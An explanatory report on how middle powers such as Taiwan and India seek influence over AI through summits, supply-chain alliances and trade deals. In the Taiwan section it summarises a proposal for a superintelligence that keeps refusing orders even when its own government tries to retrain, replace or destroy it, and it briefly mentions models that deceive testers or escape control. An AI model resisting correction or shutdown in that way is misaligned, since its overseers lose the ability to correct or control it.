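# How middle powers cooperate on AI safety and governance

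## Middle powers and the forums that govern AI

A middle power is a state that has significant economic, technical or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China. In artificial intelligence (AI), middle powers include countries as different as Britain, Japan, India, France and Singapore. Their companies and ministries buy, rent or download most of the advanced AI they use from American or Chinese firms, and since 2023 their governments have sought some influence over how those firms build it. These governments have hosted summits, set up bodies to test models, joined supply-chain alliances and, in some cases, funded their own models.

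*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One such model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run these models. A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. The usual example is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

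All middle powers are exposed to chokepoints that others hold, though some also hold their own. The United States has many export controls, which are government rules that ban the sale of a technology abroad or require a license for it. In June 2026 it ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) uses the episode to argue that a country can keep its formal sovereignty and still lose practical control of systems that its hospitals, factories and armed forces depend on.

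### Who counts as a middle power

Diplomats and scholars have used the term "middle power" since the middle of the twentieth century. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, brought it back into general use with a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that the American-led system of international rules had broken down, and that great powers now used tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce others. He argued that a smaller state that bargains alone with a great power does so from weakness, and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. He summed this up in his best-known line, "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He also said that states that acted together could share the cost of becoming less dependent.

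Carney spoke of "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, rather than a single bloc. He devoted one sentence to AI, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons" and "hyper-scalers" (giant cloud-computing companies).

He also did not say which states he had in mind. The South African Institute of International Affairs, in *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, points out that the speech leaves open whether it addresses the Western countries that have usually carried the label or states such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, which have a different history with the old rules. Struye de Swielande, in *Middle powers*, sorts the academic literature into four camps, which define the term by a state's function, capabilities, norms or behaviour, and finds no common definition among them. The choice of definition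 matters because a test of economic size easily includes India, while a test of conduct favours countries like Canada and Australia. Robertson and Carr argue that the concept still carries the assumption that middle powers are good citizens who work through multilateral bodies. Higgott (2026) argues that this picture was always overstated and that today's middle powers hedge between the major powers issue by issue. Even Canada's membership is disputed, since Kirton (2026), in *Carney’s Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World*, ranks it above the middle powers.

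The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that there are no accepted criteria for middle powers and no agreed list of them, and that states can more or less nominate themselves. The same problem arises in work on AI. The request for proposals in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on the subject and names ten countries and the European Union (EU) as examples. It does not name India, which hosted the 2026 AI summit, or Taiwan, which holds the industry's most important chokepoint, although the foundation adds that it has no fixed list.

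"Middle power" is a loose label, and the states it covers have no common plan so far, as GZERO Media observed when leaders met at the United Nations (UN) in September 2026. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that Carney's argument assumes a group that can act together over time, and that no such group exists. This objection is stronger against a general middle-power bloc than against coalitions on a single issue, since an agreement about chip-making tools needs only the few states that make them. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, similarly told GZERO Media that cooperation is more likely to succeed on narrower issues.

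### The gap in compute and money

The compute figures quoted most often in policy papers date from spring 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of total performance in its dataset at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The Paris Peace Forum's memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which calls the countries in between "AI bridge powers", repeats both figures and puts the EU's share at 5%.

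The research group Epoch AI published newer estimates, drawn from customs records, in October 2026. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world. The fall in China's share from 15% to 10% may be partly due to the method, because the older figures cover known supercomputers at one date and the newer ones cover chips delivered over several years. The American lead is growing, though. According to a Taiwanese news report on the Epoch AI data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker chips, partly because of export controls. US Treasury Secretary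 Scott Bessent puts the American share lower, at about 60% in 2025, but expects it to reach 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026).

These shares count compute by location, which overstates how much of it the middle powers control. An American company's data centre in Norway or India adds to the host country's share, but the company decides who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

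Investment is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, $5.9 billion in Britain, $4.4 billion in France, $4.3 billion in Canada, $4.1 billion in India and $1.1 billion in Japan. The thirteen countries ranked after the United States and China received about $37.5 billion combined, or 13 cents for every dollar invested in American companies. The OECD, which counts only venture capital, finds a similar pattern.

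| Approximate share of world total | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| Venture capital in AI firms, 2025 (OECD) | 75% | 5% | 20% |

Private investment figures understate China's AI spending because the state does much of the funding. Chinese government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projects total AI spending in 2026 of about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States. That would put China at about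 a quarter of the American level, compared with a twenty-third when only private investment is counted.

Public money has not done the same for the middle powers. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The five American firms spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The $230 billion includes some spending outside AI, but no plausible correction would close the gap, and few people who write about middle powers still suggest matching the leaders' spending.

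### The forums

Governments discuss AI in a crowd of overlapping forums, and middle powers have more influence in some than in others.

- **The AI summits.** Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Every host has been a middle power, and hosts shape the agenda: Britain concentrated on the dangers of frontier models, while India gave more room to access and development.
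- **The network of AI safety institutes.** An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first, now the AI Security Institute. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare testing methods. The United States was a founding member and China was not.
- **The UN bodies.** The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts summarise the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can speak. The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.
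- **The G7 and G20.** The G7 brings together the United States and six other rich democracies, and in 2023 it issued a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The G20 is wider. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all belong, and AI is one item on a mostly economic agenda.
- **Pax Silica.** The United States began this initiative in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, Brookings reports, including Japan, South Korea and the EU.
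- **The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).** China launched it in July 2026 with 29 founding members.

The United States and China both belong to the UN and the G20 and have both attended the AI summits, so a middle power might hope to talk to both at once in these forums. In Pax Silica and WAICO, a single great power convenes the group and largely writes the terms on which others join.

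### Treaties, declarations and memoranda

These forums produce documents of very different legal weight, and news reports tend to describe all of them as "agreements".

A treaty creates duties under international law, even if no court can compel a state to comply. Governments sign it, most then need their parliaments' approval to ratify it, and the whole process takes years. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. A binding treaty can still be narrow, and this one lets states leave out activities that protect their national security.

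A voluntary declaration is a political promise that ministers or leaders endorse, usually at the end of a summit, without ratification. As a result, countries can agree on declarations quickly and many can join. The United States and China both joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A signatory that later ignores its promise risks at most damage to its reputation.

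A memorandum of understanding usually has two parties and sets out practical work, such as exchanging staff, sharing test results or examining a model jointly. Like declarations, most memoranda are not legally binding, and either side can withdraw. They can still be more useful than a declaration because they name the agencies that will do the work. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed one on testing advanced models.

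The EU's AI Act binds any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, and the Astralis Foundation credits it with the first binding rules aimed at frontier developers. Few other AI governance instruments are binding. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN panel's preliminary report lists more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and describes governance as largely voluntary and concentrated in companies.

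### Five strategies and four disputes

With little compute, modest budgets and mostly voluntary agreements, middle powers have followed, or heard advisers recommend, five broad strategies:

- **Trade supply for protection.** Taiwan offers a dependable supply of chips and wants security and recognition in return.
- **Put access first.** India seeks chips, models and investment from every side, and gives limits on the technology a lower priority.
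- **Set joint limits.** The leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, in the hope that enough states acting together can bring the great powers along.
- **Prevent superintelligence.** Some researchers want a coalition that would stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.
- **Build capacity.** Other governments are paying for sovereign AI, meaning the ability to develop, choose or control the AI they depend on, alone or with partners.

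A government can follow more than one of these. Japan has signed Pax Silica and also backs Noetra, a domestic venture developing models for robots.

The strategies rest on conflicting answers to four questions. The first is how much bargaining power chips give. Taiwan's approach fails if its largest customer can build factories at home. The second is how much influence technical expertise brings. A state that can test models, or check that others are keeping an agreement, may gain a place in negotiations that its budget would never get it, or it may end up giving advice and getting nothing in return. The third is whether a coalition can withstand pressure from Washington and Beijing, each of which can offer individual members better terms for leaving. Joint limits and a ban on superintelligence both depend on a coalition that can, while India's policy of dealing with everyone is a hedge in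 case it can't. The fourth is what the summits, UN bodies and bilateral deals have delivered so far, and whether any of them has changed what a frontier developer does.

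## Taiwan: offering chip supply in return for security and recognition

A middle power can stay aligned with the United States and ask for something in return. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the broadest case for this in an essay focused on Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centres, under American law. It also expects the United States to gain an economic and military lead that would leave other countries dependent on its goodwill. But the United States can't be sure of building superintelligence before China, or of winning the industrial expansion that would follow. For now it needs partners to supply chips and chip-making equipment and to support it diplomatically and militarily. Forethought concludes that middle powers should help the United States stay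 ahead, and should demand guarantees while their help still matters.

Forethought's first priority is guaranteed access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for allied armed forces. A model creates little economic value without factories, skilled staff, suppliers and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States, so countries that can use the best models might keep a large share of the gains. To make access hard to withdraw, Forethought suggests that governments host secure data centres for the AI companies, invest heavily in those companies once they go public, and adopt AI so widely that the companies would lose a great deal by cutting them off. Much later, allies might demand kill switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington ended access.

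As a fallback, in case they lose their economic and military weight anyway, middle powers would insist that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought argues that the United States might agree because it would give up little. It could still become as rich as it liked, and in exchange other states would cooperate and have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

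Forethought acknowledges weaknesses in both the demand and the fallback. A demand has force only if refusing it would hurt the United States, and the only alternative partner Forethought can find is China. Middle powers would have to be willing to sell their chips and equipment there, which it concedes is far outside what politicians will currently discuss. For the fallback to bind the United States permanently, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the government tried to retrain it, replace it or bomb its data centres. Americans would in effect have permanently handed military and political power to an AI, and other countries would find it very hard to check that they had. Forethought adds that middle powers' leverage shrinks as the American lead grows, so those that wait will get less.

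Because of TSMC, Taiwan has more to bargain with than any other country on Forethought's list. But it is the least able to threaten a switch to China, the one threat on which Forethought's plan relies, because China claims it as a province and is the power it needs protection from. Taiwan also has different priorities, wanting arms, lower tariffs and treatment as a government much more than access to frontier models.

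### Ways round exclusion

Taiwan lost its seat in the UN in 1971. It is also outside the three main international standards organisations: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) (Jackson School of International Studies, *Taiwan’s Expanding International Cyberspace*, 2024). ISO and the IEC jointly write technical standards for AI, so Taiwan has no vote on rules its companies may have to follow.

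Officials have found some ways round this. At one UN Internet Governance Forum, Paraguay, which recognises Taiwan, brought in a telepresence robot so that Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, could speak at a government-only session. A less awkward method is to use the National Institute of Cyber Security, which is overseen by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) but is nominally non-governmental. Ministry officials can therefore join international bodies as members of the technical community, as Tang did at the 2023 forum. This works only where an organisation admits participants who don't represent states, and it doesn't let Taiwan speak or vote as a government. Officials can also hold side events next to meetings they can't enter. According to the Jackson School article, if Beijing warns delegates to stay away, the warning may draw attention to Taiwan's exclusion.

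Tang's own reputation has also helped Taiwan gain access to international discussions. In November 2024, after leaving office as a minister, Tang attended the San Francisco meeting at which the AI safety institutes launched their network. Taiwan did not become a member. Tang describes going there to share how Taiwan deals with the harms of AI-generated content. The rest of Tang's account is mostly about open-source models and chatbots whose wording doesn't match local usage. Taiwan knows a lot about both subjects, but neither has much to do with testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

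The ministry also brings foreign experts to Taipei. According to MODA's *International AI Expert Exchange*, Hayun Kang of a South Korean government research institute joined a symposium on sovereign AI in October 2025. Arisa Ema, a Japanese scholar who had sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, came in January 2026 to discuss public participation and the differences between Japanese and Taiwanese rules. These are working-level contacts, and the people Ema met included a section chief and two systems analysts.

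Taiwan can also align its own laws with other countries' rules. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the Act took effect on 14 January 2026. In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, Mok and Chu (2026) see a wish for such alignment in the Act's definition of AI, its clause on international cooperation, and its requirement that the Ministry of Digital Affairs draw up a risk classification that follows international standards. They think this will help foreign companies and governments trust Taiwan as a supplier.

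Mok and Chu place the Act closer to the lighter American and Japanese approaches than to those of the EU and South Korea. It has only 20 clauses and sets no specific penalties. Clause 11 gives priority to new technology where AI regulation conflicts with existing law, and clause 17 spares developers from paying compensation for high-risk applications that are still in research. Mok and Chu's main criticism is that the Act doesn't explain how citizens could enforce its promises on digital rights.

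Much of the Act's detail has yet to be written. In May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai set out a timetable, reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). Government agencies had until July to assess the risks of their own AI use, and ministries have until January 2028 to write rules for their sectors. Until then, the Act shows foreign governments which direction Taiwan intends to take but places very few requirements on AI companies.

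### The exchange with Washington

Taiwan has gained more from direct talks with the United States. In December 2025 Washington invited it to the first Pax Silica summit as a "special guest" (TaiwanPlus, *Taiwan Invited As Special Guest to US Pax Silica Summit*) but left it off the list of official partners. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said Washington didn't want to duplicate talks already under way with Taiwan. Asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he requested "a little bit of room" for sensitive bilateral conversations, according to Focus Taiwan.

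Taiwan and the United States announced a trade deal on 15 January 2026. Taiwanese chip and technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment, according to the Commerce Department fact sheet quoted in Thompson Hine SmarTrade's *U.S. and Taiwan sign agreement on trade investment* (2026). In return, Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% and let companies building American chip plants import some chips tariff-free during construction. TTNews' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking* adds the two pledges together, which makes the deal look larger than it is, because Taiwan's government would pay out on the guarantees only if borrowers failed to repay their loans.

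On 27 January the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, met Helberg in Washington, and the two sides signed a joint statement endorsing the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration and setting out cooperation on economic security. They also discussed drones, critical minerals, undersea cables and satellites. Taiwan's economy ministry said both sides agreed that peace in the Taiwan Strait was "crucial to global economic security and prosperity", according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan, US talk AI at high-level forum* (2026). This may have been the meeting's most valuable statement for Taipei, because it connected the chip trade to the island's safety.

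The joint statement Taiwan signed in January didn't make it a member of Pax Silica. In March, Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim sent a recorded message to the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings members of Congress together with technology executives. She cited both $250 billion pledges, called Taiwan "more than just essential", and said it would welcome the chance to take part in Pax Silica. *VP Hsiao highlights Taiwan-U.S. AI collaboration* (Sean Lin, 2026) describes this as a call for Taiwan's inclusion.

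Taiwan's status has not changed since. Isabel Hou, the deputy digital minister, represented Taiwan at the second summit in June as a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). In early November the State Department's website still gave Taiwan that label, with a note that it supports the declaration's principles through the January statement. The page listed 25 signatories, up from eight at the start, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

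The gap between participants and signatories may now grow. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI supply chains. The signatories included India but not Taiwan, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. The signatories resolve to set up working groups "among us", according to the text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Taiwan makes the supply chain's most advanced chips, but under that wording it would need an invitation to discuss the chain's security.

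Helberg's explanation, that Washington was avoiding duplicate talks, made sense in December 2025 but is less convincing now that the bilateral statement is ten months old and the group has tripled in size. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security* describes Taiwan's status as deliberate, "part of the design". The most likely reason is that Beijing would object to any document that Taiwan signed as an equal of sovereign states. Washington is similarly cautious in trade. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a deal that the two sides reached "under the auspices of" their unofficial representative offices, for the benefit of "both territories".

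Taipei still counts this as progress towards recognition. After the June summit, its foreign ministry said that work on secure supply chains would increase the influence of Taiwanese industry and so widen Taiwan's "international space", according to CNA's *台灣出席矽盛世峰會 外交部：強化高科技供應鏈合作* (2026). The claim is reasonable as far as access goes, since a deputy minister from a government that Washington doesn't formally recognise attended alongside ministers and diplomats from governments that it does.

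The security return is harder to see, and Taiwan's chips have not kept its security out of talks between the United States and China. Hsiao pointed to provisions in the 2026 American defence budget law that support joint development of drones and defences against them. But in May 2026 President Trump said that delivery of a major arms package could depend on the progress of relations between the United States and China, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), which called President Lai Ching-te's speech later that month "damage control". When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he urged the United States to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, by China's account of the meeting. ABC Color's *Canciller taiwanés pide estrechar lazos con Estados Unidos durante viaje a Texas* (2026) notes that this would be a substantial change, because the official American position is only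 that it doesn't support independence. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said in November that he expected no major changes from the next meeting between Trump and Xi.

### Chip diplomacy in September 2026

Lai made Taiwan's case to a wider audience at SEMICON Taiwan, the chip industry's trade show in Taipei, in the first week of September. Unusually, he spoke at two events in one day. He presented Taiwan as a democratic and reliable supplier that was expanding abroad to create "shared prosperity". The foreign guests came with requests, according to the Reuters story *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (AsiaOne, 2026). The United States wanted more factories, and Kung said at the opening of the American pavilion that Taiwanese companies were planning another $20 billion of investment there. That same week, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that tariffs were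 coming for chip companies that don't manufacture in the United States. The European Commission sent an official, Kilian Gross, to promote its Chips Act 2.0 to Taiwanese companies, hoping they would invest in Europe as well.

Taiwan has made some concrete deals with governments that don't recognise it, mostly through companies. The best known in Asia is in Gujarat, in western India, where Tata Electronics agreed in 2024 to build a chip factory with technology from Powerchip, a smaller Taiwanese manufacturer. The partners planned to produce up to 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month, for mature chips used in products such as cars and displays. In Dresden, TSMC has a joint venture with Europe's Bosch, Infineon and NXP to make chips for cars and industry. Neither project makes the advanced chips that train frontier models, so Taiwan can offer this kind of help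 widely without giving up its chokepoint in advanced chips.

These deals suit Taiwan because a contract between companies doesn't require either government to recognise the other. For the same reason, they bring Taiwan little protection. India gets a chip industry but has no obligation to help Taiwan in a crisis. Officials have also made smaller agreements. The Jackson School article describes one under which Taiwan and Lithuania recognise each other's electronic signatures, and mentions cooperation with the Czech Republic that extends to intelligence.

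Taiwan also courts countries that have joined Pax Silica. In Manila in September, James Huang, who chairs Taiwan's trade promotion council, said that Taiwanese companies could become partners in a planned AI and chip project in the Philippines, and that the country could become a regional centre for chip packaging, according to *Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says* (2026). No deal accompanied the offer. Critics in the Philippines fear that the project could displace Indigenous communities, and one senator has asked for an inquiry.

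Kumar (2026), in *Technogeopolitics and Middle Power*, groups Taiwan and India as "technology-oriented" middle powers and observes that such states respond very differently to the same contest between the United States and China. Pax Silica shows that these differences have little to do with chips. India has signed both Pax Silica declarations even though it makes no leading AI chips. Its advantage over Taiwan is that its statehood is undisputed.

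### A voice on AI safety

Taiwan's dealings with Washington cover a lot of AI, but very little of that concerns the dangers of frontier models. MODA listed "AI governance" among the subjects of the January talks. The ministry said this meant a trustworthy body of Traditional Chinese text for training language models, and joint projects in third countries to promote trustworthy AI. MODA had already collected more than 3,000 datasets for the corpus. Taiwan's government fears Chinese propaganda, so it has good reason to care what models learn about Taiwan, but the corpus would not help anyone find out whether a model can assist in a cyberattack or deceive its testers.

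The talks had moved a little closer to safety by September, when the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, led a delegation to Washington. He said Taiwan now evaluates foreign AI models and passes the results to the companies so they can improve. The evaluations test how well a model understands Taiwanese subjects. The delegation also discussed frontier AI, threat intelligence and crisis exercises with American officials and think tanks. It talked with OpenAI about using advanced models to find software vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, according to United Daily News. Taiwan faces frequent cyberattacks, so it has experience that others lack and a testing institute could use. The ministry's account of the trip includes no agreement to examine models before release and no role for Taiwan in American testing.

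Taiwan has started to ask for a role in AI safety. In a *Foreign Affairs* article on 3 November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued that AI safety depends on hardware as well as models, and that Taiwan has expertise in hardware. He proposed that Taiwan and the United States work together on cybersecurity, testing standards and reliable manufacturing, according to a summary in United Daily News. The idea is sensible, since some proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements rely on features built into chips. The State Department's reply praised Taiwan's manufacturing and democracy and welcomed TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona, according to a Voice of America report carried by China Money Network. The quoted remarks don't address his proposal to cooperate on safety.

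Taiwan has so far gained lower tariffs, closer ties on drones and supply chains, and regular meetings with senior officials. On AI safety, it is heard from time to time but has no part in decisions. Full membership of Pax Silica might not change this. At the June summit, the participating governments were expected to sign a Declaration on AI Opportunity that commits them to "pro-growth" AI policies and investment in infrastructure. The network of safety institutes might be a better route, since it mainly does testing and Tang has already been a guest, but there too Taiwan would need an invitation from the members.

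### Whether factories abroad spend the asset

Many Taiwanese worry that their government is trading away the source of Taiwan's influence. Under the "silicon shield" idea, the United States has a strong interest in defending Taiwan as long as it depends on Taiwanese chips. Every advanced factory in Arizona reduces that interest a little. Trump's administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of his term. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that the administration's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and raised doubts about the shield. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026, but Trump still says that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry.

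Taipei replies that the shield will last because nobody can move the industry quickly. Taiwanese officials called the 40% goal "impossible" in February. In *Foreign Affairs*, Lin Chia-lung argued that the United States would take many years to match Taiwan's scale, suppliers and engineers, and that even a large expansion would meet only a small part of American demand for AI. He added that Taiwanese companies assemble about 90% of the world's servers, so American dependence goes well beyond chips. On this view, the Arizona plants strengthen a partnership that both sides need and benefit from. He answered the charge of theft by saying that Taiwan's factories had lowered American costs and let American companies concentrate on design.

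The reply is strong for the next few years. In May 2026, only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was operating, according to the Stimson Center, and demand for AI chips is growing fast enough to absorb whatever Taiwan and the United States make. The reply is weaker over a decade if Taiwanese companies keep building abroad under threat of tariffs. At SEMICON, Young Liu, the chairman of the server maker Foxconn, said that companies now had to think about how to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". Tien Wu of ASE, the largest chip packaging company, agreed, and added: "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

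Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that if China took Taiwan, it could destroy America's best hope of staying ahead in AI. The more the AI race depends on Taiwanese factories, the more Beijing stands to gain from seizing or disabling them. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right, producing some chips in Arizona might make Taiwan safer, because an attack would do less damage to the United States. But it would also give Washington less reason to intervene, and Taipei can't know in advance which effect would be larger.

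The terms of the exchange add to the risk. An American president can raise a tariff or delay an arms shipment in a day, but TSMC can't easily take back a finished factory in Arizona. Forethought recommends guarantees that a partner could enforce without relying on Washington's goodwill, and Taiwan has none. It has a joint statement, a tariff rate, and chips that the United States can't replace for several more years.

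## India: access first, with ties to every side

India has no chokepoint like Taiwan's, but it has a seat at the UN and the world's largest population. Its government has used that standing to argue that countries without advanced AI need to get access to it before, or at least while, the world decides how to limit it. It has also avoided relying on a single supplier, joining Washington's supply-chain alliance while defending a state-backed company that sells access to Chinese models.

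### Why access might come first

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), makes the economic case for putting access first. He called AI probably the last chance for the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) to grow rich before its people grow old, in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. If he is right, a slowdown in AI would hurt these countries most, because India and others like it still need that growth to reach the incomes, hospitals and schools that rich countries already have.

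Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, bases his argument on safety. He chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at the summit that India hosted in February 2026. In Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), an interview for the think tank Carnegie India, he says that the Global South lacks a clear idea of what safe AI means in its own conditions, as well as the datasets and benchmarks (standard tests) to check for it. A medical chatbot could pass every English-language test and still give dangerous advice in Bhojpuri, and the fault would be discovered only after patients had used it. Rules written only by countries that can test models will cover the dangers those countries know about. The Global Network Initiative, which held consultations on four continents before the summit, likewise concluded that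 AI's most immediate effects are appearing in multilingual, unequal places with few resources, and that people there should help shape the rules.

India's case for access grew stronger in 2026. Anthropic had given several Indian agencies access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The agencies included Cert-In (the national computer emergency team) and the centre that protects critical infrastructure. They lost that access when the United States restricted foreigners' use of the model, according to Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models*. By July Cert-In was rehearsing with models that Krishnan put at 60–70% of frontier capability, so that it would be ready when access to stronger ones returned. Access was a safety measure for India's cyber agencies because, without it, they had to hope that no attacker would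 get a frontier model first.

The argument for access is weaker for other dangers. Access helps with harms that arise where people use AI, such as bad advice or unpatched software, but does much less about a model that helps someone design a pathogen or escapes its developers' control. Those harms could reach India whether or not it has compute, and wider access to the most capable models could make some of them more likely. Ravindran recognizes part of this problem. He finds it "even more concerning" than Mythos that open-weight models, which anyone can download, now seem to have significant abilities of the same kind, but he still considers open models a net benefit for safety.

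Ravindran also objects to opening a conversation in the Global South with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" when AI could improve basic health care and education. The figure is rhetorical, and he offers no estimate to support it, but his objection depends heavily on the risk being that small. Better clinics might reasonably come before a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but not before a one-in-a-hundred chance. The case for access therefore justifies adding it to the safety agenda, but justifies putting it ahead of safety only for people who already think the largest risks are tiny.

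### The New Delhi summit and its Declaration

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to take place in the Global South. It admitted 300,000 people, whereas Britain's summit had been a closed meeting, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Seven working groups, each with an Indian chair and foreign co-chairs, prepared the agenda, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Ravindran's group had co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, and admitted governments and international organisations but no companies.

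The main product was the New Delhi Declaration, dated 19 February. It has seven pillars, which India calls *chakras*, and under each one the governments acknowledge at least one voluntary project. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published includes these:

| Pillar | Voluntary instrument | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation |
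| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries copy successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Collect tools, benchmarks and good practice in one place |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect researchers and pool their capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Spread practices that widen access to services |
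| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Prepare workers for an economy that uses AI |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Make AI systems sturdier and less hungry for energy |

None of these is binding. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text, and the governments only "take note" of most of the projects, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without committing to it. The Charter comes closest to India's central aim, but its signatories do not promise to supply chips, models or money.

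The Declaration has two short paragraphs on trusted AI, in which the governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear anywhere in the Declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials sent to member states on 10 February, has almost identical wording, so governments had largely settled the text before the summit began.

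Press reports give different totals for the endorsers because countries kept joining. When the summit closed, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the total was 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). At the end of May 2026, the official list on the foreign ministry's website had 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It included the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan were missing, a notable gap for a summit held in the name of the Global South.

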